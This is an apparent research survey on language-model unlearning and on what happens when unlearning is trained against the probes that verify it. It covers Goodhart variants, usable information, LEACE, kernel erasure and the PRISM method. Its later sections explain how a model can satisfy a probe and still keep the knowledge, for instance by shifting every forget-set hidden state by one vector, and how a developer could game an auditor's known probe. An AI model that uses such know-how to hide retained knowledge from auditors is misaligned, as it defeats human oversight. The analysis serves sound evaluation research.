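# Training unlearning against the probes that verify it

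## Unlearning, probes and Goodhart's law

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models might want this because a person has withdrawn consent to the use of their data, because a publisher objects to the copying of its books, or because they don't want the model to help anyone build a biological weapon. Retraining on a cleaned dataset would deal with the personal data and the books, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request.

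A model's answers don't reliably show whether unlearning removed any knowledge, so researchers also examine the numbers the model computes while producing them. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the unwanted knowledge in those numbers. Some unlearning methods also train the model until the probe fails. The probe is then subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. The probe may fail because the knowledge is gone, or only because the knowledge is now in a form that the probe can't detect.

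### The objective and the retrained reference

Unlearning begins with two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as good as before. Each set gets a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the general form as

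$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\theta_0$ their values before unlearning. The retain loss $L_r$ is the model's average error on the retain set, $\Omega$ is an optional penalty for moving away from the original parameters, and $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss $L_f$. Gradient ascent, a simple choice, uses the negative of the prediction error on the forget set, so training makes the model worse on those examples.

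The formula allows the forget loss $L_f$ to depend on hidden states as well as the model's output. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). The forget loss may be lower when hidden states are close to some harmless target, or when a probe cannot read a label from them.

Unlearning should ideally match the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the training data $D$ without the forget set $F$, but this is hard to achieve. Training involves chance, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call unlearning exact when the unlearned models follow the same distribution, and approximate when the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal and call the rest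 suppression, editing or refusal. Most of the literature uses the word more broadly, partly because some targets have no clean forget set. For example, knowledge of how to grow a virus may come from thousands of documents that nobody has listed.

Where researchers can build the reference, the right target is its score on forget-set questions rather than the lowest possible score. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a model that never saw the forget set may still give a partly correct answer by reasoning or guessing. Retrained models also differ from each other, so the target is a range. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, first measured that natural variation and then tested whether unlearned models fell within it. On its six measures of internal similarity, nearly every reading of an unlearned model fell outside the range.

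### From outputs to hidden states

Early tests of unlearning looked only at what a model wrote. A well-known case is the "Who's Harry Potter" model, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on text with the novels' names and terms swapped for generic ones. It scored 77% below the original on their automatic measure of how familiar with the books the model seemed from its completions. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that it answered trivia questions about as well as the original. Probes on its hidden states recovered the right answers to easy questions as accurately as before unlearning. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity measure favored the method, because a high score required terms from the novels, which the training had taught the model to avoid.

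A silent output and an informative hidden state can coexist because the last step of a language model is a matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. If the matrix ignores some direction, the hidden state can vary along it without any effect on the text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give an example from a news benchmark. The unlearned model, asked for the year of a certain party, answered 2004. A decoder that they trained on the hidden states of an earlier layer wrote 2005, which is correct. (A decoder is anything that reads information out of hidden states; a probe is one sort.)

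A single example proves little, but Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at scale in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They examined 398 public models that other researchers had unlearned with eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. On questions where a model did not reveal the author, they translated its middle layers into vocabulary terms and checked whether part of the author's name ranked among the top ten tokens. This sometimes happened in the retrained reference too, but it happened more often in 85% of the unlearned models, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

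### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose that a model's hidden state had only two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where real ones have hundreds or thousands. A researcher runs 100 texts through the model, half about virology and half about cooking, and records the hidden state at the last token of one layer. Logistic regression, the commonest form of probe, then looks for weights and a constant that make

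$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b)}}$$

close to 1 for the virology texts and close to 0 for the recipes. Say it settles on $w_1=2$, $w_2=-1$ and $b=-1$. A new text with hidden state $(2,1)$ gets a weighted sum of 2 and so $p=0.88$, which counts as virology. A text at $(0,1)$ gets $-2$ and $p=0.12$, which counts as cooking. The researcher tries the probe on 40 texts that played no part in the fitting, and it labels 36 correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The language model has not changed at any point.

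Fitting a probe in practice involves a few more choices. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted each probe on 500 responses from a small model. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one, and fitted a separate logistic regression for each layer. They kept layer 20 of 34, which had the best AUC on separate examples. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked toxic response gets a higher score than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe family is a set of probes with the same form and fitting method.

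A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, illustrates this by asking whether a score of 87.8 is high. Probes do surprisingly well even on models with random weights, because any network's activations retain some information about the input. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang fit the same probe to randomised labels and subtract its score on those from its score on the real ones. If a probe with two possible answers is right 10% of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time, so the sensible figure to report is orientation-corrected accuracy, the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

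In unlearning, the most important comparison is with the retrained reference. A probe result is clean if the probe scores no better than expected on a model that never had the knowledge. Belinkov notes that researchers take a low score to mean either that the hidden states lack the property or that they do not hold it in a usable form. The difference matters for unlearning because, in the second case, the knowledge may still be in the model.

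### Topic, memorisation and answers

It also matters what the probe predicts. The virology probe above predicts a text's topic, and *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses a label of this type, harmful or harmless, in its unlearning objective. A topic probe is a poor measure of knowledge, since a model that had never read a virology paper could still tell one from a recipe by the vocabulary. The probe's clean level is therefore well above guessing, and a model that can no longer make the distinction has lost something that the retrained reference would have. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. Even a model retrained without one class could still group that class together to some degree, because its pictures resemble those in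 the remaining classes.

Other probes predict whether the model has memorised a text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) paired the opening of the MIT software licence, which a small model recites almost word for word, with a paraphrase in the same style that it does not know. A probe fitted on one such pair reaches an accuracy of 1.000 by telling the wordings apart, so its score is not evidence of memorisation. They therefore fitted the probe on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen. They then subtracted the accuracy that the same procedure reaches between two paraphrases, neither of them memorised. The average difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across the three models they tried. Memorisation does not explain all of this difference, because a model with random weights still showed 0.188, against 0.323 for its trained counterpart.

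The third possible label is the answer to a question. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduces a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Because a model might keep such knowledge and merely refuse to share it, the paper also describes a test with a linear probe. After unlearning, the probe was fitted on half of the questions to choose among the four options, then tested on the other half. It did only slightly better than chance, and the paper concludes that the knowledge was not just hidden. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model can fail such a test if unlearning disturbs the ranking of a few options at a single position, even though the full answer can still be recovered by other means.

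A probe can fail on one of these labels while another probe succeeds. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their memorisation probe used at one layer, the probe's advantage there dropped from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the licence. A developer who had checked only that probe would have believed that the text was largely gone.

Two results for RMU, an unlearning method that shifts hidden states directly, differ sharply but don't refute each other, because they come from different measurements on different models. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) measured how much information about forget-set membership logistic probes could still extract after unlearning. RMU left the least of the five methods compared, with 0.08 bits on a Llama model, against 0.41 for gradient ascent and 0.002 for the retrained reference.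 Song and colleagues looked for an author's name instead, using a different readout. On their scale, where 0 is the reference and 1 the original model, the median RMU model scored 0.88, which is close to no removal. The method's settings also matter a great deal, since the RMU models that Song and colleagues singled out for closer study scored from 0.05 to 0.59.

### When the probe becomes the target

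In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The usual version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relation to the goal. In unlearning, the goal is to remove the knowledge, and the proxy is a probe's failure to detect it.

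Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. A laboratory that makes fifty unlearned models and releases the one with the cleanest probe result has the same problem. The released model is probably better than average, but not as good as its probe result suggests.

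Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Most of the evidence that a low probe score goes with missing knowledge comes from models that were not trained against a probe. Training against one may produce hidden states unlike any in that evidence.

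Causal Goodhart fits this case most closely. Knowledge in the model's parameters shapes the hidden state, which determines the probe's score. An objective that acts on the hidden state can therefore change the score without changing the knowledge in the parameters.

Unlike these three variants, which don't require anyone to cheat, adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against a learned score, sets this variant aside because the researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score on purpose. A more ordinary example of such a party is a developer who has to show an auditor a clean result and knows in advance which probe the auditor will use.

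El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does damage. Song and colleagues report what looks like the strong version. They added their own measure of hidden knowledge to an unlearning objective, and as they raised its weight from 0 to 10, the measure fell from 0.67 to 0.55, an apparent improvement. But they also ran a relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten authors to see whether knowledge of the others returns, and the revival rate rose from 0.283 to 0.387. This shows that a hidden-state score can improve while the knowledge becomes easier to bring back. The result comes from one benchmark with three training runs per setting, and the measure is computed from the model itself, with no classifier fitted to labels.

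Fitted probes make the same problem worse, because an objective can include only a few of the many possible probes, and anyone with access to the model can later fit another. Can an objective defined on hidden states make knowledge unreadable to the chosen probes but leave it readable to others?

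## What a family of decoders can and cannot read

### A secret in two coordinates

It can, as an example with a two-coordinate hidden state shows. The coordinates $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, independently of each other, and the secret is whether they are equal. The four possible hidden states are equally likely. The last column of the table shows the guesses of a rule that answers "different" when $a-b$ is greater than 1 and "equal" otherwise.

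| $a$ | $b$ | Secret | $ab$ | Rule's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | equal | $+1$ | equal |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | equal | $+1$ | equal |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | different | $-1$ | different |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | different | $-1$ | equal |

Logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ learns nothing here, however many examples it gets. The "equal" and "different" states both average to $(0,0)$, so any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average for both answers. The best fit sets both weights to zero and gives a probability of 0.5 every time. Its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the right answer, is therefore 1 bit.

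The rule in the table divides the plane with a straight line and gets three of the four cases right, the most any line can. A line gives each state a score $w_1a+w_2b+c$ and classifies it as "equal" if the score is positive. The scores of the two "equal" states add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two "different" states. A line that got all four right would make the first total positive and the second not, which is impossible because the totals are the same.

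Logistic regression does not learn the three-out-of-four rule, because the rule's one mistake adds too much to the loss. With the score $1-a+b$, which gives the guesses in the table, the loss is 0.45 bits for each right answer and 4.40 bits for the wrong one. The average is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the coin's 1 bit. Rescaling the score never brings the average below 1 bit.

A probe that receives the product $ab$ as its input gets every case right, because the product is $+1$ exactly when the coordinates are equal. This probe and the straight line use the same hidden state, so whether a label is decodable depends on the family of decoders. A label is decodable by a family if some member predicts it better than the best constant guess. Decodability also depends on the scoring rule, since the straight line beats a constant on accuracy but not on cross-entropy.

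### Mutual information and usable information

The standard measure of what one variable reveals about another is mutual information. Write $X$ for the hidden state, $Y$ for the label and $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Then

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

In the example, the secret is a fair coin flip, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The hidden state determines the secret, so $H(Y\mid X)$ is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Each coordinate alone has zero mutual information with the secret, so a search that examined one coordinate at a time would find nothing.

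No invertible change of the hidden state alters its mutual information with the label, since a decoder could undo the change first. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give this as a reason to prefer mutual information to kernel-based measures for judging how much of a hidden state survives an edit. But an invertible change can greatly affect what a probe reads. Replacing $(a,b)$ with $(a,ab)$ loses nothing, because $a$ times $ab$ is $b$ again. The second coordinate is now the secret, so logistic regression reads it perfectly. The reverse step can hide a linearly readable secret from every linear probe, even though the hidden state still contains the full bit.

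Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does register such changes. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors and compare the lowest loss that the family can reach with and without the hidden state:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big].$$

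Here $f[X]$ is the probability distribution that the predictor outputs given $X$, and $f[\varnothing]$ is the one it outputs with no input. The family must allow its members to ignore the input, which keeps the quantity from going negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information (or V-information) equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is $R^2$ times the variance of the target. In the two-coordinate example, usable information is 0 bits for logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ and 1 bit for logistic regression on $ab$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high mutual information but low usable information.

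Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap with encryption. An intercepted message in a public-key cipher such as RSA has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any realistic reader, the message is almost useless until it is decrypted, even though decryption adds no mutual information.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which holds that no function $t$ of the hidden state $X$ can raise its mutual information with the label $Y$: $I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$. The usual argument is that whatever a decoder $f$ can recover from $t(X)$ can also be recovered from $X$ by applying $t$ and then $f$. This argument fails for a restricted family of decoders, which may contain $f$ but not the combination of $t$ and $f$. For example, the family of linear probes includes logistic regression but not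 multiplication followed by logistic regression.

Neural networks perform such steps all the time. In the example, $ab=|a+b|-1$, and a layer with two ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero) can compute $|a+b|$. A linear probe would then miss the secret at one layer and find it at the next, although the later layer has no more information about it.

Requiring unlearning to bring the mutual information between hidden states and answers to zero would avoid the need to choose a family of decoders, but it makes little sense for factual knowledge. Take a fixed list of questions with one correct answer each. If the model's hidden states differ from question to question, they identify the question and therefore determine the answer, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. This is true even of the retrained reference, which never saw the answers. A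 decoder could exploit this information only by memorising the list. Unlearning should instead reduce how much of the answer a decoder can get from the hidden state without already knowing it, and this depends on which decoders are allowed.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which has no comparably reliable estimator in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if the decoder family is not too complex, the estimate from a sample is close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Auditors still have to choose how strong a decoder to use, since a rich family can overfit and a poor one can miss information that is present.

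A successful probe sets a minimum on the information a hidden state holds about a label, but a failed probe sets no maximum. The minimum comes from Fano's inequality. If the probe has a low error rate $e$, the mutual information between the hidden state $X$ and the label $Y$ satisfies $I(X;Y)\ge H(Y)-h(e)$, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If a probe is right 90% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no label, the hidden state must hold at least 0.53 bits of information about it. Goel and colleagues use the same inequality for their membership probes, but in a looser form that gives no bound when the label has only two values. They recognise the asymmetry in their own measure of residual knowledge, which depends on a decoder family. They treat a high value as proof that information remains and allow that the true amount could be higher.

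### When every linear probe must fail

Logistic regression failed in the example because the two classes had the same mean. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept such as gender from hidden states, proves that this is the only way in which it can fail completely. A hidden state $X$ linearly guards a label $Y$ if no affine predictor, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, $b+WX$, achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant. This has to hold for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. (With a convex loss, the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses.) The theorem is that $X$ linearly guards $Y$ if and only if

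$$\mathbb E[X\mid Y=i]=\mathbb E[X]\quad\text{for every class } i.$$

To see that equal means are sufficient, replace every hidden state by the mean of its class. By Jensen's inequality, which states the convexity property for expectations, this cannot raise the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(b+WX,Y)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb E[X\mid Y],Y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb E[X],Y)\big].$$

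The last step uses the equality of the means. The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor, so no affine predictor has lower loss than the best constant one.

For the other direction, take logistic regression with two classes, where class 1 has probability $\pi$. The best constant prediction is $\pi$. Now ask whether a small change in the weights, starting from zero, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

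$$\mathbb E[(\pi-Y)X]=\pi(1-\pi)\big(\mathbb E[X\mid Y=0]-\mathbb E[X\mid Y=1]\big).$$

If the class means differ, the slope is not zero, and a small step against it gives a probe with lower loss than the constant one. So if the constant probe is optimal, the means must be equal. The paper proves the same for any number of classes.

The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with the label, so the condition is easy to impose. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Among all affine edits that achieve linear guardedness, it changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, it reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting a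 person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession from the same vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A linear classifier can still get three out of four cases right on perfectly guarded data, so the guarantee is narrower than the abstract's claim that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that practitioners estimate the means from the data they use to fit the eraser, so the guarantee holds for that data but not automatically for new examples.

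Combining several linear predictors can also defeat it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier cannot leak the erased concept, but that those of a linear classifier with more classes can leak it completely. In the two-coordinate example, a classifier trained to identify which of the four states it sees needs only four weighted sums, $a+b$, $a-b$, $-a+b$ and $-a-b$. It then picks the state with the largest sum, which is a nonlinear step. Anyone who knows the table can use that state to look up the secret.

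There is still a serious argument for using linear probes. If a network mostly uses linearly available information, knowledge in any other form is of little use to it. LEACE tested how much models depend on such information by erasing linearly available information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer in turn. This raised the loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relied on linearly readable grammar. But nobody had trained the model to hide its grammar from a linear probe, so the result does not show what form the information would take after such training.

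### Erasure against nonlinear decoders

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem to polynomial predictors. A predictor of degree $N$ can do no better than a constant if the classes agree in all their moments up to order $N$ (the means, the average products of two coordinates, the average products of three, and so on). For cross-entropy, the condition is also necessary. In the product example, linear predictors fail because the means agree, but a quadratic predictor succeeds because the average of $ab$ is $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. If the secret is $abc$, the product of three coordinates, quadratic predictors also fail and a cubic one is needed. The same construction works for any number of coordinates, so an auditor who stops at any fixed degree cannot be sure of having caught every secret.

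A common way to go beyond linear predictors is to use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. Its value is their dot product in a larger space of features, which don't have to be computed explicitly. A decoder that is linear in these features is nonlinear in the original vector. For example, the features of the degree-2 polynomial kernel $(1+x^\top x')^2$ include all products of two coordinates, including $ab$.

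Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, tested both linear and kernel erasure. Their linear method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses a singular value decomposition of the covariance matrix between the vectors and the label to find the directions that covary most with the label, then deletes them. They applied it to GloVe vectors for 15,000 words, half associated with men and half with women. They had chosen the words by their position along the line from "he" to "she", so a linear classifier could at first tell the halves apart perfectly. After SAL removed two directions, the linear classifier was right 50.2% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict the gender after SAL had removed thirty directions.

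The kernel version, kSAL, performs the same deletion in the kernel's feature space. After it removed two directions, accuracy fell to 44.5% for a classifier with the polynomial kernel and 50.2% for one with an RBF kernel, whose similarity score falls with distance. Flipping the polynomial classifier's predictions would give 55.5% accuracy, so its result is not quite at chance. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that current methods remove information only with respect to a specific class of classifiers, and that kernels reduce this problem but don't solve it.

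Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* how narrow that protection can be. They again used gender as the concept, and set an eraser for GloVe and BERT vectors against an adversary with a chosen kernel. After purely linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with more than 99% accuracy. Their kernelized eraser protected against an adversary with the same kernel, but adversaries with other kernels could still recover gender.

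Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space stops only decoders that are linear in that space. A decoder that combines those features nonlinearly can still succeed, just as one that multiplies $a$ by $b$ succeeds in the original space. Their method, Obliviator, aims to make the vector and label statistically independent. It trains an encoder to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of the vector and functions of the label. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent, and then no decoder can predict the label better than a constant guess.

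To test this, Akbari and colleagues trained several nonlinear classifiers on the erased vectors and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance on all three of their main tasks. With the best earlier method, it stayed 12 to 14 points above chance on vectors from a fine-tuned BERT and 8 to 12 points above on vectors from the original BERT. Some of the earlier methods were designed to resist nonlinear decoders.

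This erasure also removes other information. Simai and colleagues compared methods on the biographies at a setting where a classifier could guess gender correctly only about 56% of the time, which they describe as roughly chance. Profession could then be predicted from Obliviator's vectors with 56% accuracy, or 61% if the method could use profession labels during erasure. With their own method, accuracy was about 74%. It trains an encoder whose output should be independent of gender, together with a decoder that has to rebuild the original vector from that output and the gender label. This pushes the encoder to keep everything except gender. On vectors from a small Llama model, their method again preserved profession better, with 81% accuracy against 66–74%, but the classifier still guessed gender correctly 63% of the time.

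Simai and colleagues also prove that if a representation achieves both perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, no nonlinear decoder can recover the concept from it. They note that training on a finite sample may not produce such a representation. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. If the remaining content reveals the concept, no method can preserve all of that content and fully erase the concept.

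Other theoretical work meets a similar obstacle. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can survive perfect erasure and constructs a function that guarantees such erasure, but the function requires knowing the distribution of the vectors over a finite set of values, which is hard to estimate from few examples. *LEACE* conjectures that without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can stop every nonlinear decoder and leave the other information intact. The worst case is again encryption, where a vector might contain the concept in a form that is infeasible to decode, so an eraser could hardly locate and remove it.

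Erasing a label for one family of decoders can even make the label easier for another family to read. Quirke and Belrose built a quadratic version of LEACE that gives all classes the same means and covariances, and applied it to the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Because the edit differs from class to class, it can leave a trace of the label in higher-order patterns. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly from the edited images. Two image networks with more sophisticated architectures also learned poorly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

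All of these methods transform the data or the hidden states and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Unlearning changes the parameters, so the model can adapt to whatever the objective measures. LEACE considers building its constraint into training but leaves open whether gradient-based optimisation would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

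## How a model can satisfy a probe and keep the knowledge

### Frozen, refitted and jointly trained probes

A developer who includes a probe in the forget loss can freeze it for the whole run, refit it at intervals, or train it adversarially alongside the model, and each choice gives the model a different gradient.

Take a logistic probe with score $z=w\cdot h+b$, which gives a text with hidden state $h$ a probability $p$ of belonging to the forget set. A natural loss for a forget-set text is $-\log(1-p)$, which is low when the probe is confident that the text is harmless. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

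$$\nabla_h\big[-\log(1-p)\big]=p\,w.$$

Training changes the parameters so that the hidden state moves against this gradient, in the direction $-w$. The virology probe described earlier had weights 2 and $-1$ and a constant of $-1$, and it gave the text at $(2,1)$ a probability of 0.88. If the state itself could take one gradient step with step size 1, it would land near $(0.24,1.88)$, where the probability is 0.08 and the gradient is less than a tenth as strong.

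With a frozen probe, $w$ never changes, so the loss pushes every forget-set state in the same direction. The loss doesn't depend on the other directions, of which there may be thousands. Once $p$ is close to zero, the push fades, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

A refitted probe gives the same formula with a new $w$ after each refit. Rupa and Andy, who also train models against their memorisation probes, refit the probes every 25 steps because the direction moves during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train models to be less harmful, and updated or refitted the probe after every training step. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees from its starting point.

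In the joint design, the probe tries to classify well and the model tries to make it classify badly:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb E\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\phi$ the probe's, and $y$ is 1 for forget-set texts and 0 for retain-set texts. The gradient is $(1-p)w$ on a forget-set state and $-p\,w$ on a retain-set state, so training pushes the two groups together. The push is weak when the probe is confident and correct, which can slow the start of training. It disappears when the best probe does no better than a constant guess. For linear probes, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that the two groups then have equal means.

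The loss $-\log(1-p)$ does not require this, whether the probe is frozen or refitted. It falls as forget-set states move to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, and it keeps falling as they move further in than the states of any harmless text. Nothing in training would push them that far in a model that was never trained on the forget set.

### PRISM

PRISM, a method Yan and colleagues published in September 2025, uses a frozen probe, which is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The probe's input is the average of the model's hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of a text. Yan and colleagues train it on the original model to distinguish undesired texts from harmless ones.

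The probe is trained adversarially, on both the original input vector for each example and a copy with every coordinate shifted by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the probe's loss. This should make its decisions stable under small changes to the hidden state, so someone who rewords a harmful prompt would have to move the state further to get past the probe.

Yan and colleagues then freeze the probe and train the model to minimise

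$$L_{\text{probe}}(\theta;x)=-\log p_{\phi^*}\big(y=0\mid h_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\phi^*$ denotes the frozen probe's parameters and $y=0$ is the harmless class. This is the loss from the previous section with a nonlinear probe. They note that its gradient shrinks as the probe becomes more confident, and they count this as an advantage because small changes to the hidden state then hardly affect the probe's loss. But a confident classifier gives a flat loss whether or not the knowledge is still there.

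The probe loss has a small weight, at most 0.05 or 0.085 depending on the benchmark. Most of the forget loss comes from negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability the model assigns to forget-set text. PRISM also evaluates the forget gradient at slightly perturbed parameters to make the unlearning harder to reverse. It then removes the part of that gradient that conflicts with the retain set.

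The table gives the results for a model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from the books match the original text, and the knowledge score measures how well it answers questions about the books. Relearning means 100 steps of fine-tuning on samples from the forget set.

| Score | Original | PRISM | PRISM without the probe loss |
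|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim, after unlearning | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge, after unlearning | 45.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retain-set knowledge | 69.4 | 49.6 | 36.5 |
| Verbatim, after relearning | – | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge, after relearning | – | 33.0 | 41.0 |

The model reached the two zeros without the probe, so the probe does not explain them. The probe loss did help preserve retain-set knowledge, and it limited how much knowledge returned after fine-tuning, but the knowledge score still recovered to 72% of its original value. Some of this recovery may be new learning, because the fine-tuning texts came from the forget set.

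The benefit also depends on the layer. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe at twelve layers. At five of them, more verbatim text came back than without any probe loss. The best and worst results came from layers 23 and 21, only two layers apart, so much of the variation may be chance. The knowledge score after relearning was more consistent, and was lower with the probe than without it at all twelve layers.

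PRISM did less well on other data. On a set of news articles, the knowledge score fell only from 63.9 to 45.5. The verbatim score fell from 58.3 to zero, but 100 steps of relearning brought it back to 56.0. On the biology questions of the WMDP benchmark, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.1%, which is about chance for four options. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, so the model had also lost much of its general knowledge.

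### Adding one vector to every state

A model could in principle satisfy PRISM's probe by adding the same vector $v$ to every forget-set state. This is an argument about what the loss permits, and Yan and colleagues do not report that it happened. If each state $h_i$ becomes $h_i+v$, the difference between any two states is unchanged:

$$(h_i+v)-(h_j+v)=h_i-h_j.$$

For a linear probe with weight vector $w$, adding $v=-c\,w$ to every state lowers every score by $c\lVert w\rVert^2$, so a large enough $c$ brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The differences between states stay the same, so the states still contain whatever distinguished one fact from another.

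PRISM's probe is nonlinear, but much the same argument applies. The output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate far enough along almost any straight line, and this rate depends only on the line's direction. If the harmless score rises faster than the undesired score in some direction, one long step in that direction can move all the forget-set states to the harmless side.

The rest of PRISM's objective doesn't rule this out. The retain loss applies only to other texts. But NPO requires the model to stop producing the forgotten text, so the added vector would also have to disrupt the output.

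There is evidence that a model can satisfy a probe and keep the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to shift each forget-set state from its original value by a fixed vector. With a random vector, the WMDP accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The vector had to stay the same throughout training. In a separate comparison, drawing a new one at each step left WMDP accuracy at 53.1%.

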